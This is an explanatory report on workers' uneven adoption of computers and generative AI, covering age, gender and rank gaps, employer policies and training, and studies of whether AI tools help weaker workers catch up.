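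When labor-augmenting technology reached an occupation, employment rose and average pay hardly changed. But workers already in the job earned 1 to 1.7 percent less over the next five years, while newcomers earned 2.4 to 4.1 percent more than similar workers had earned there before. The losses fell on workers over 35 and on the best paid, and those in the top 5 percent of earners for their occupation and industry lost 4.6 percent. Kogan and colleagues take this as a sign that much expertise is specific to one generation of tools, so people who have mastered the old system have the most to lose from a new one. An office can therefore seem to have adapted smoothly even though its experienced staff have lost pay relative to new hires.

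The results for labor-saving technology were different. Exposed workers earned 2.2 to 2.9 percent less over five years regardless of age, and education and prior pay made little difference. Being young and quick to learn seems to offer no protection when the technology replaces the task. This matters for secretaries because office workers were among the white-collar workers most exposed to it. These results may not contradict the finding that older office workers fared worst, because Kogan and colleagues looked only at people between 25 and 55, and the largest effects on retirement in the computer study came between 55 and 64. They also observed patents, not who used the new tools, so they cannot say whether the workers who lost earnings were slow adopters. When an industry as a whole innovated more, they found that earnings rose for workers across it, including those whose own tasks the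 technology didn't affect.

Older workers who leave are also more likely to leave permanently. In *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy*, Pizzinelli and Tavares (2025) found that between 2010 and 2019, unemployed young men with college degrees took just under three months on average to find a job, and their older counterparts took about two months longer. Older workers also changed occupations and industries less often. Some people moved away from new machines without retiring. Belbase and Chen mention that when typesetting machines spread, older typesetters who could not keep up with the faster pace often moved to towns that didn't have the machines yet, which would have looked like a closing gap in a local survey.

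A better test includes people who have left work as well as those still working. Komp-Leukkunen studied about 2,400 Danes and Finns aged 51 to 70, who were interviewed in 2017 about their whole careers. Those who had ever used a computer at work had much higher odds of still working, about seven times higher in Denmark and three times higher in Finland. Among those who had used one, though, training made no significant difference, and the number of years since they started made almost none. Komp-Leukkunen concludes that computers stop being an obstacle once nearly everyone uses them. But people who had used a computer at work were also more likely to have had desk jobs, which are easier to keep doing at 65 than bricklaying, and the analysis did not control for occupation or education. The study is better evidence about the period when nearly everyone used computers than about how adopting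 them late affected workers while they were still spreading.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The computer gap took about 30 years to close. The IBM personal computer went on sale in the early 1980s, the gap peaked around the end of that decade, and it was gone by the mid-2010s. That was long enough for retirement and generational turnover to close much of it, since everyone now aged 50 to 69 will have left that age bracket in 20 years. Generative AI is moving much faster, as the St. Louis Fed's figures for managers showed. If AI keeps that pace, today's older workers will have to learn it themselves or leave, because younger colleagues will not replace them in time to raise the average for their age group.

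AI's quick spread also looks more like the unexpected jumps that Bartel and Sicherman linked to earlier retirement than the steady change that kept people at work. But people now entering their sixties already know how to use computers, and Hudomiet and Willis expect them to face less competition from the smaller generations behind them. They also note that computers have made work less physically tiring, which helps people stay. Still, they expect AI to keep making older workers' skills obsolete.

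A faster rollout also makes the effects harder to measure. The computer study could compare occupations with one another because accountants, secretaries and foremen got computers in different years. ChatGPT reached all of them at once, so researchers mostly have to compare more and less exposed occupations before and after a single date. Their estimates therefore also pick up anything else that affected exposed jobs after that date.

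*Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* (Sanzenbacher, 2026) uses the same Current Population Survey to make that comparison for Americans aged 55 and over. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, older workers in jobs more exposed to AI were less likely to stop working than those in less exposed jobs. Most of that advantage has since disappeared. The predicted share who stop working each year rises from 8.7 to 11.1 percent for computer programmers and from 13.5 to 13.7 percent for painters. Programmers never had a knowledge gap with computers, so adopting one technology early may not protect workers much when the next one arrives.

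The way older workers leave their jobs also seems to have changed. The computer gap pushed them out of the labor force without raising unemployment. Since ChatGPT's release, Sanzenbacher finds a significant rise in unemployment among older workers in exposed jobs and no change in the share who say they have retired. Unlike the secretaries who retired early, these workers still want jobs and appear in the official unemployment figures. Some may give up and retire later, which a survey that compares people's answers only a year apart would miss. Sanzenbacher also warns that cuts to government research could have hurt exposed jobs independently of AI, while a boom in AI start-ups could be hiding some of the damage.

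The study measures how exposed each occupation is to AI, but not how quickly the people in it started using AI. A programmer who lost her job might have been the first in her office to try it or the last. To find out, researchers would have to ask people who have left their jobs whether they had used it.

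## Who is slow to take up generative AI, and why

A detailed early record of who took up generative AI comes from Denmark. For *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people in 11 exposed occupations, from office clerks and teachers to software developers, between November 2023 and January 2024. They invited 100,000 workers and received about 18,000 complete responses. Denmark's statistics office sent the invitations, so the researchers could link each response to official registers of the person's jobs, pay and wealth. The pay records date from 2022, so using ChatGPT cannot have caused any pay difference they show between users and non-users.

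About a year after ChatGPT's launch, 41 percent of these workers had used it for work, ranging from 65 percent of marketing professionals to 12 percent of financial advisers. Almost everyone had heard of it. Within the same occupation, a worker ten years older than a colleague was about 7 percentage points less likely to have used it. Among workers of the same age, those with ten more years in the occupation were about 6 points less likely to have used it. Women were 16 points less likely to have used it than men in the same occupation. The gap was still 12 points between women and men of similar age, experience and pay who did similar tasks in the same workplace.

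ChatGPT users earned slightly more than non-users even before its release, although they were younger and less experienced. Humlum and Vestergaard think this suggests that the more able people in each age group were quicker to try it. The difference is small, since a worker would have to earn more than twice as much to match the effect on use of being 15 years younger. Years of schooling and school grades were unrelated to use, so if pay does reflect ability here, it reflects a kind that schools don't measure.

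People who had not used ChatGPT estimated that it could halve the time needed for 31 percent of their tasks, close to the 33 percent estimated by people who had used it. Yet non-users planned to use it within the next two weeks for only about 3 percent of the tasks where they expected such large savings.

To test whether better information would increase use, Humlum and Vestergaard told a random group of participants how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save on their tasks. The participants changed their estimates, and the change was still present in a survey two weeks later, but they used ChatGPT no more than those who received no information. Two weeks is a short time to change a working habit, and people often ignore this kind of information. Still, the result makes it unlikely that Danish non-users held back mainly because they underestimated the tool.

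The researchers also asked people why they did not plan to use ChatGPT for tasks where they thought it would save a lot of time. The most common answers were that they needed training (42 percent) and that their employer restricted its use (36 percent). Fewer than 9 percent said they feared becoming redundant or dependent on the technology.

### Who uses AI in 2026

The Danish figures are almost three years old, and many more people now use AI. In August 2026, 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's tracking page *Artificial Intelligence*. About 32 percent used it at least a few times a week, which Gallup calls frequent use, and 16 percent used it daily. Estimates vary by survey. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant 2026) cites a two-year study by Gallup and two partner organizations in which 28 percent used it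 at least weekly.

Most of the recent growth in AI use comes from people who had already started using it. Between February and August 2026, Gallup found that frequent use rose four points and total use rose three, so the share of occasional users fell slightly. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, tracked more than 30,000 employees in a Gallup panel and found that growth in frequent use after 2024 came mainly from occasional users. By mid-2025, about one in three occasional users went on to become frequent users. Comparatively few people moved straight from not using AI to using it frequently.

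Slow adopters may not catch up on their own. If results improve with practice, occasional users will get better at using AI, while the 47 percent of employees who hardly ever use it will get almost no practice.

The gaps between groups have changed in different ways. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* compares leaders, managers and individual contributors (employees who manage nobody). Kemp's *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* compares jobs that people could reasonably do from home with other jobs. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) covers American adults' use of chatbots, at work or elsewhere.

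| Groups compared | Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders and individual contributors | Frequent use at work | 17% and 9% (2023) | 51% and 26% (second quarter of 2026) | Gallup |
| Managers and individual contributors | Frequent use at work | 15% and 9% (2023) | 36% and 26% (second quarter of 2026) | Gallup |
| Remote-capable and other jobs | Frequent use at work | 13% and 8% (second quarter of 2023) | 40% and 17% (fourth quarter of 2025) | Kemp |
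| Remote-capable and other jobs | Any use at work | 28% and 15% (second quarter of 2023) | 66% and 32% (fourth quarter of 2025) | Kemp |
| Men and women | Any chatbot use | 39% and 28% (2024) | 50% and 47% (February 2026) | Pew |

Leaders were about twice as likely as individual contributors to use AI frequently in 2023, and they still are, though the gap between them has grown from 8 percentage points to 25. When a technology spreads at a similar rate in two groups that start from different levels, the gap in points grows at first and shrinks only once most of the leading group has adopted it. The age gap in computer use followed a similar path, widening until around 1990 and then closing. The gap between remote-capable and other jobs looks more likely to last because it has also grown in relative terms. Remote-capable workers were 1.6 times as likely as others to use AI frequently in 2023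 and 2.4 times as likely by the end of 2025.

### Jobs with little use for AI

Much of this variation comes from the work people do. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analyzed face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly from the first half of 2024. Interviewers asked whether people used AI tools such as ChatGPT in their work to simplify complex mental tasks or get recommendations. Overall, 12 percent said yes, with national shares ranging from under 3 percent in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Henseke then ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, using a version of Eloundou and colleagues' scores. Only 1.5 percent of workers in the least exposed fifth used AI, compared with nearly 25 percent in the most exposed fifth.

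A cleaner who never uses AI is not a slow adopter in the sense used here, because hardly any other cleaners use it. The same is true of many people in the table whose jobs can't be done from home. They may still be worse off as AI spreads, but their employers can't fix that by training them to use it.

Among people in exposed jobs, occupation explains less about who uses AI. In Henseke's most exposed fifth, three out of four workers did not use AI in 2024. In a Danish survey of 11 exposed occupations, 59 percent of workers had never used ChatGPT for work.

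Non-users' opinions of AI also depend on which jobs a survey covers. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports on a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees, in which 39 percent of non-users whose employers make AI available did not believe it could help with their work. Non-users in Denmark were much more positive, probably because Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed only people in occupations exposed to AI, while Gallup's sample includes shop assistants and machine operators, many of whom may be right that AI can't help with their work.

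It is harder to explain why office support staff use AI less than the content of their jobs would predict. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* offers one possible reason. Among employees who use AI, those in service and office support jobs were more likely than others to say that it had little effect on their productivity or made it worse. The tools may suit secretaries' work less well than the exposure scores suggest, or secretaries may have received worse tools or less help with them. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

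Rank also partly reflects the type of job. Kemp found that in organizations that make AI available, 67 percent of leaders used it frequently, compared with 52 percent of managers and 46 percent of individual contributors. The 21-point gap between leaders and individual contributors is the same as it was among all employees a few months earlier, so access alone doesn't remove it. Kemp attributes the gap to leaders spending more of their time writing, planning and analyzing, which suits current tools. So the people who decide on deployment are also the people whose own work AI helps most, and Kemp warns organizations against judging AI's usefulness only from the roles closest to decision-making.

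### Restrictions, tools and training

Employer restrictions were common in Denmark, especially in occupations that handle sensitive information. Among financial advisers who expected large time savings from ChatGPT, 82 percent reported some obstacle to using it, compared with 35 percent of software developers. The advisers' low take-up therefore reflects their employers' rules more than their willingness to learn.

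Restrictions can also disappear quickly. By August 2026, according to Gallup, 29 percent of American finance employees used AI every day, more than in any other industry except technology. The comparison is loose because it crosses countries and American banks employ programmers and analysts as well as advisers. But if a group moves from near the bottom to near the top in AI use in under three years, restrictions probably held it back more than lack of ability did.

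Humlum and Vestergaard describe the early spread of ChatGPT as the work of individual employees, with many employers passive or opposed. Employers have since become more involved. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that 47 percent of American employees said in the second quarter of 2026 that their organization had integrated AI tools, up from 41 percent a quarter earlier. Gallup's August figure is 49 percent. But only 26 percent said their employer had communicated a clear plan for AI, so many people have the software without knowing what they may use it for.

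The best evidence on what employers can do comes from *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which reports surveys that asked the same questions in the US and six European countries. The surveys covered several thousand workers per country in mid-2025 and again in early 2026. In the 2026 survey, 43 percent of American workers used generative AI for their job, compared with 36 percent in the UK and 26 percent in Italy. In the US, 53 percent of people in workplaces with more than 250 employees used AI, compared with 26 percent in workplaces with fewer than ten.

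Bick and colleagues then asked how much of the gap between countries would disappear if Europe had the same mix of workers and employers as the US. The gap averaged about 11 points across the two surveys. Differences in occupation, industry, firm size, education, age and sex accounted for 55 percent of it, and adding whether employers encouraged staff to use AI accounted for nearly all of it. This statistical accounting cannot show that encouragement causes use, because employers may encourage AI most where their staff already like it.

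The evidence on training is conflicting. The Danes named lack of training as their biggest obstacle. But when Bick and colleagues compared similar workers, encouragement and access to tools strongly predicted use, while AI training did not. Henseke's results are mixed. In exposed occupations, people who had received any workplace training in the past year were more likely than colleagues to use AI, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after allowing for education, type of task and how much say people had at work. Across countries, exposed workers were more likely to use AI where training of all kinds was widespread, even after allowing for how many people worked with computers, though that comparison has only 35 data points.

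These findings would be consistent if many people who say they need training mean something else by it. Among Danes who had already used ChatGPT and thought it could save them a lot of time, only 13 percent said they needed training before using it on the job. Humlum and Vestergaard suspect that some of the stated need is reluctance to try the tool. If so, an hour of trying it with a colleague might help as much as a course. But the people who tried it may have been those who needed no help, in which case the rest would benefit from a course.

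It is also possible that training works, but that the firms that train staff are nearly always the ones that provide the tools and urge staff to use them. It would then be hard to tell from a survey what training does alone. None of these studies assigned training at random. An employer could test its effect by training half of a department this month and the other half in three months, and comparing the two groups in between.

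So far, there is clearer evidence for giving workers AI tools and permission to use them than for offering courses. But courses may still help, since training kept some older workers in their jobs during the computer era. Courses may also improve how well people use AI, which can't be measured by asking only whether they use it.

### Managers

Managers seem to matter a great deal to how often employees use AI in Gallup's data. In organizations that make AI available, 78 percent of employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported its use were frequent users, compared with 44 percent of other employees. Frequent use was also more common among employees who strongly agreed that the tools fit well with their existing systems (88 percent against 55) or that their organization had clear AI policies (68 against 47). Makridis found that a clear AI strategy was the strongest predictor of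 frequent use that he examined in the panel. Employees who said their organization had one were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently, after allowing for demographic differences.

Employees reported all of these measures themselves. Those who use AI every day have more reason to know their employer's policy and notice their manager's interest, while non-users may have missed the same announcement. Makridis also found that employees were more likely to perceive a clear strategy if they received good feedback and trusted their leaders, which suggests that they were partly rating their managers in general. A good manager may well increase AI use, but the true effect is probably much smaller than 27 or 34 points.

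Henseke offers some independent support for the idea that the working environment affects who uses AI. Employees in the same exposed occupation were more likely to use AI if their organization consulted them on goals and let them influence decisions about their work, even after allowing for education and the kind of tasks they did. Neither workplace size nor control over the order and speed of one's own tasks made a clear difference once Henseke allowed for the other factors. Having a say may partly reflect seniority. Even so, a simple dislike of technology does not easily explain the pattern, since the same person might adopt AI quickly in one company and slowly in another.

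### Workers who decline

Some workers have AI tools and choose not to use them. In the February 2026 survey, Gallup asked employees in organizations that make AI available about their reasons and let them give several.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Concerns about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethical opposition to using AI | 43% | 25% |
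| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

Privacy worries are nearly as common among infrequent users as among non-users, so they seem to reduce how much people use AI more than they keep people from starting. The two groups differ more in ethical opposition and doubts about usefulness, which Kemp treats as the main barriers to starting.

The Danish respondents, by contrast, mostly named obstacles that an employer could remove. The difference is partly due to the questions, because Humlum and Vestergaard asked only about tasks where people already thought ChatGPT would save a lot of time, which leaves out people who see no use for it. Timing probably matters too. By 2026, many of the Danes who lacked only permission would have received it, and the remaining non-users in any country would include a larger share of people who object. If that is right, the obstacles that employers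 can easily remove will explain less and less of the remaining gap.

Workers' stated reasons for not using AI are not always their real ones. An accountant who says they prefer their current methods may have worked out that a new tool would take a month to learn and save ten minutes a week, or may never have looked into one. Danish journalists and teachers sometimes avoided ChatGPT because it made their work less enjoyable, which is a good reason that no training course would address. Customer service staff were more likely to fear that AI would replace them or make them dependent on it. They have some grounds for worry, since American employees report layoffs more often in organizations that have adopted AI.

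In a badly run workplace, it may also be sensible for workers to hold off on using AI until their employer has sorted out its rules. Makridis found that frequent users who saw no clear strategy from their employer reported more burnout than people who did not use AI frequently, and that much of the difference disappeared where employees saw a clear strategy. This does not prove that AI causes burnout, because overworked people may turn to AI when they are already exhausted.

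### Age, sex and rank

Of the gaps in AI use, the one between younger and older workers shows the least sign of closing. In the seven countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed in 2025 and 2026, workers aged 45 or under were 14 percentage points more likely to use AI than older workers. An earlier Danish survey found a gap of 7 points for every ten years of age. The average worker over 45 is about 20 years older than the average worker aged 45 or under, so the Danish figure also implies a gap of about 14 points. The surveys cover different countries and kinds of work, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the age gap did not shrink much between them.

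Older workers may use generative AI less because their expertise leaves them less to gain from it. The Danes were about twice as likely to say that ChatGPT saves less time for people with more expertise as to say that it saves more, and many named their own expertise as a reason they would gain less than the average worker. That would fit the lower use among experienced people of any age. The horizon argument would predict a steeper drop in the last few years before retirement, but Humlum and Vestergaard's estimate can't test this because it assumes the same drop for every year of age. If expertise is the main reason, the tool helps older workers less, and an employer that pushes them to use it may gain little.

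The gap between men and women is closing, at least for light use. In Europe in 2024, 13.8 percent of men and 9.7 percent of women used AI at work, a 4-point gap that made women about 30 percent less likely than men to use it. The later seven-country surveys also found an average gap of 4 points, but by then about a third of all workers used AI, so women were only roughly 10 percent less likely to use it. In Pew's American surveys, men and women are almost equally likely to ever use a chatbot, but men are still ahead in daily use (27 percent to 20) and in using chatbots for tasks at work (40 percent to 35 among employed adults). Pew asked the question slightly differently in 2024, which may account for some of the change.

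Averages across all jobs also understate the remaining gender gap. Henseke found no difference between men and women in the least exposed occupations, but in the most exposed fifth, men were 7.5 percentage points more likely to use AI than women in the same occupations. Education did not explain this gap. When Henseke compared men and women with the same education and seniority, the overall gap grew, because European women had qualifications that usually go with higher use. The Danish gap of 16 points was measured earlier and only in exposed occupations, so comparing it directly with Pew's 5-point gap in use at work would exaggerate how much the gap has narrowed.

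Danish women were as optimistic as men about how much time ChatGPT could save, though less sure of their estimates. The information experiment changed their beliefs more than men's. Among those who held back, women were more likely to say they needed training, while men more often named employer restrictions and data confidentiality. In an American poll by Lean In, an organization that campaigns for women's advancement at work, 37 percent of men but only 30 percent of women said their manager encouraged them to use AI. Men who had used AI at work were also more likely to have received praise for it. Ethical reservations play a part too, with 22 percent of women and 16 percent of men having them. Pew found that women were about twice as likely to expect AI to harm them personally over the next 20 years as to expect it to benefit them, while men were evenly split. Some of the remaining gap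 is therefore a difference in opinion, which better support from managers might not remove.

The gaps in AI use by rank and income are still growing. Makridis found that nearly 46 percent of employees earning more than $180,000 used AI frequently by early 2026, compared with about 19 percent of those earning under $48,000, and that the gap had widened. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reports that AI users are more likely to already hold quality jobs. Most of the difference probably reflects the kind of work that well-paid people do and the tools and encouragement that come with it. Differences between countries are growing as well. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the share of workers using AI rose by 3.6 percentage points in the US but by about one point or less in Germany, France and Italy, the three countries where it was already lowest.

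## Whether generative AI helps weaker workers catch up

Uneven take-up would matter less if AI narrowed the skill gaps among the people who use it. The first large studies suggested that it does. They covered customer support agents, office professionals and management consultants using tools from 2020 to 2023, and the weaker performers in each group gained the most. Later evidence is more mixed. Long-time users of one chatbot seem to get better results than newcomers, and a group of expert programmers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had sped them up.

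### Support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large American company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and used chat to answer technical questions from small business owners in the US. A chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what had gone wrong. The company gave some agents an assistant that used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to suggest replies during the chat. Only the agents saw the suggestions, which they could edit or ignore.

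The company could train only a few agents at a time, so members of the same team got the assistant in different months, mostly in the fall and winter of 2020–21. This let the researchers compare agents who had it with colleagues who were still waiting. Managers decided who went first, and if they favored their best people, the comparison would overstate the tool's effect. But the gains were at least as large when the researchers used the date an agent's team first got the tool instead of the agent's own start date.

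Agents resolved about two issues an hour without the assistant and 15 percent more with it, on average. The researchers ranked agents by their earlier speed, success rate and customer satisfaction. With the assistant, the bottom fifth resolved 36 percent more issues an hour. The top fifth showed no significant gain and solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems than before. New hires with the assistant reached 2.5 issues an hour after two months, which took agents without it eight to ten months.

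Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passes the best agents' habits on to beginners. Its developer trained it on past chats and gave extra weight to those handled by top performers. Some of their habits are hard to put in a manual, such as asking more questions before suggesting a fix. The assistant mostly showed the best agents methods they already used. These agents may have done slightly worse because accepting an adequate suggestion is easier than writing a better reply.

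Weaker agents began to write more like strong ones in their chats, which supports this explanation. Evidence from times when the assistant crashed supports it too. Agents who had used the assistant for a few months still finished chats faster during an outage than they had before they got it. This was true of agents who had followed its suggestions closely, but not of those who often ignored them. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the agents who followed the suggestions may already have been keener to learn. Still, some agents seem to have learned the work itself, and not just how to use the tool.

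*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a more recent experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. The company chose at random which of 5,940 recently hired customer service agents would get an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. The researchers estimate that access raised the customer ratings of the bottom fifth of agents by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. It lowered the ratings of the top fifth by about 0.3 points, and slightly more of their customers came back with the same problem. Top agents who used the assistant seem to have spent longer in other chats before returning to a customer, which may explain why customers liked their service less.

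The gain at the bottom is probably smaller than this estimate. Ni and colleagues sorted agents by their ratings over the previous four weeks, and people who have just had a bad month tend to do better the next month anyway. The estimated gain is almost as large as the whole rise in ratings among the bottom agents who had the tool, from 2.18 to 2.98. If both figures are right, similar agents without the tool hardly recovered, which would be surprising. The assistant also did not lead to better solutions on average. Customers of agents who had it were as likely as other customers to return within three days with the same problem, probably because Alibaba's rules still limited what an agent could offer.

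### Writers and consultants

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals online in early 2023, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each completed two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the two tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT. Experienced people from the same occupation graded the work without knowing who had used AI. On the second task, the ChatGPT group took 40 percent less time than the others and received grades 18 percent higher.

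To measure inequality, Noy and Zhang looked at how well a person's grade on the first task predicted their grade on the second. The correlation was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. With ChatGPT, people who did badly on the first task gained one or two points on a seven-point scale, while those who did well kept their grades and finished about ten minutes sooner.

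The gap shrank largely because people submitted text that ChatGPT had written. A third of the ChatGPT group said they submitted its first answer unedited, and those who edited spent only about three minutes on the task after pasting in the text. Longer editing did not raise their grades, and ChatGPT's raw answers scored as well as those participants submitted. If two people submit nearly the same text, their grades are weak evidence of what either can do. The weaker writers' output caught up, but the experiment provides no evidence that they became better writers.

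The tasks also suited ChatGPT. A short prompt could describe each one completely, and none required knowledge of a particular company or careful fact-checking. Two weeks later, about a third of the people who weren't using ChatGPT in their jobs said it was not useful there, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products. But trying it seems to have changed habits, which hearing about its benefits did not do in the Danish survey. Two months after the experiment, 42 percent of the ChatGPT group had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27 percent of the others.

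*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did more difficult tasks. About half worked on 18 tasks that the researchers had already found GPT-4 could do well, such as thinking up a new shoe and writing its press release. A randomly chosen control group had no AI. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12 percent more of the tasks than the control group, worked about 25 percent faster and produced work that graders scored about a third higher. Consultants who had done worst on an earlier test improved most, though the top half also gained. Some of the difference may again be a natural recovery from a bad first score, because the comparison between halves covers only people who had AI.

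The other consultants got a task that the researchers had designed to make GPT-4 fail. They had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but crucial details were in the notes, and GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion. Without AI, 84.5 percent of consultants gave the right answer, compared with 70.6 percent of those with AI and 60 percent of those with AI and a short course on writing prompts. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong.

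The course had helped slightly on the shoe tasks, so it did teach people to use the tool. But on the brand task, the trained group spent the least time and made the most mistakes. The gap between the two AI groups is not quite statistically significant, so the course may not have done any harm, but it clearly did not teach people when to doubt the answer. We can't tell from the 2023 result how often such tasks come up at work, and current models might solve this one. The consultants couldn't tell from how hard a task looked whether AI would handle it well, which is what Dell'Acqua and colleagues mean by a "jagged" frontier.

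When workers have to judge AI advice for themselves, those who are already good at their jobs may benefit more. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a study by Otis and colleagues of small-scale entrepreneurs in Kenya, in which stronger performers benefited from AI advice and weaker ones tended to do worse when they followed it. A small shop owner has to choose which advice to follow and may not find out for months that a plan was bad, whereas a support agent can see within a minute how a customer reacts to a suggestion.

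### Whether practice makes better users

The early experiments gave people a tool and compared them by how good they were at their jobs. Anthropic (2026) instead compared users of its chatbot by how long they had been using it. In a sample of a million conversations from one week in February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than other users to have a successful conversation. The difference was about 3 points between people who brought the same kind of task, and about 4 points after also adjusting for model, country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

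The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* explains that Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded, by rating anonymized transcripts on whether the conversation had achieved its goal. A transcript can show that a user got the spreadsheet formula they wanted, but not whether the formula gave the right totals the next day. Experienced users may also state their goals more clearly, which would make success easier to recognize as well as to achieve.

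According to The Decoder, long-term Claude users were 8.7 points less likely than newer users to simply hand over an instruction, and they more often went back and forth to improve the result. They also used Claude more for work and for tasks that required more education. Anthropic considers these differences consistent with people learning by doing.

But early adopters may have been different from the start. Many were probably more technical, and comparing people within the same task cannot remove all of that difference, because a programmer and a beginner can ask for the same thing with very different background knowledge. People who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude, which would drop them from Anthropic's sample. Suppose 100 people sign up, and half succeed in 55 percent of their conversations and half in 75 percent, for an average of 65 percent. If 30 people from the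 weaker half quit within six months, the average among the remaining 70 is about 69 percent, even though nobody has improved.

Following the same people from their first week onward would separate learning from these effects, and Anthropic says it will be able to separate them more cleanly over time. For now, the 4-point difference is weak evidence that practice improves results, and the effect is small even if practice explains all of it. Anthropic still warns that the difference could deepen inequality, because the people with the most practice also tend to use AI for high-skill work.

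### Programmers who thought they were faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The study, run for the research group METR, tested 16 programmers on large public software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones could be done with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

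Lack of practice may have played a part, since only 44 percent had ever used Cursor, the code editor most of them used for AI help. They also knew their projects very well, which left less for the tool to add, as with the best support agents. The trial included no beginners, so it can't show whether AI would narrow the gap between these programmers and weaker ones. It casts doubt on surveys that measure proficiency by asking people how much time AI saves them.

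METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning programmers 18 percent less time with AI and the new recruits 4 percent less. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from no effect. The plausible range for the returning group ran from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more.

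METR thinks the true time savings are probably larger because the most enthusiastic AI users were missing from the study. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from joining.

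The change from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster is not clear evidence that programmers learned to use AI, because the tools improved between the two trials and the ten programmers who came back may differ from the six who did not. A survey of 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers by METR (2026) is also inconclusive. People with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains from them, but METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier mismatch between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed that AI made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could see the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

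### Why the results differ

The best explanation for these differences is how much the tool leaves to the user. Alibaba's assistant showed a suggestion next to the chat, which the agent could send with one click. The developers had already decided what the tool was for and when it should offer help, so using it took little skill. Someone using a general chatbot has to notice that a task might suit AI, explain it, judge the answer and perhaps ask again. People get better at these steps with practice, and knowing the subject helps with most of them.

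The same chatbot can therefore narrow gaps in one setting and reward skill in another. Noy and Zhang used ChatGPT, a general-purpose tool, but they chose the task and wrote the instructions, so participants could paste them in. At work, a manager is more likely to say that a client seems unhappy and ask someone to deal with it. An employee who can turn that into a good prompt and spot a bad reply has an advantage that the experiment removed.

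This explanation fits the evidence, but no one has tested it directly. The studies also measure different things, since the early experiments compared strong and weak workers, while Anthropic compared experienced and new users. A weak writer could be a very practiced user of Claude, so AI could narrow the gap in writing while opening another in how well people use AI. To test the explanation directly, researchers could give half of an office a built-in assistant and the other half a general chatbot, then compare the gap between the strongest and weakest workers in each half a year later.

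### When the weakest use it least

Experiments also hide unequal take-up, because the researchers or the employer give the tool to everyone in the test group. Outside an experiment, a tool that helps weaker workers most can still leave them further behind if few of them use it. Suppose an office has 100 weaker workers who each finish 10 cases a day and 100 stronger workers who each finish 15. A new tool lets a weaker worker finish 30 percent more cases and a stronger one 10 percent more.

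| Weaker workers using the tool | Stronger workers using the tool | Average cases, weaker | Average cases, stronger | Difference | Stronger average as a multiple of weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 1.50 |
| All | All | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 | 1.27 |
| 50% | 80% | 11.5 | 16.2 | 4.7 | 1.41 |
| 30% | 80% | 10.9 | 16.2 | 5.3 | 1.49 |
| 20% | 80% | 10.6 | 16.2 | 5.6 | 1.53 |

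If everybody uses the tool, the gap between the two groups shrinks from 5 cases a day to 3.5. If only 20 percent of the weaker workers and 80 percent of the stronger ones use it, the gap grows to 5.6, even though each weaker user gains three times as much in percentage terms. The weaker group also falls behind in relative terms, because a group's average gain is its take-up multiplied by the gain per user, which in the last row is 6 percent for the weaker group and 8 percent for the stronger. Output also becomes unequal among the weaker workers, since the 20 who use the tool now finish 13 cases a day while the other 80 still finish 10.

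Practice can widen the gap further. If 80 percent of the stronger workers use the tool, and practice lets those users produce 20 percent more with it than without it, the stronger group averages 17.4 cases. Its lead would then be larger than before the tool arrived, even if half of the weaker workers used the tool.

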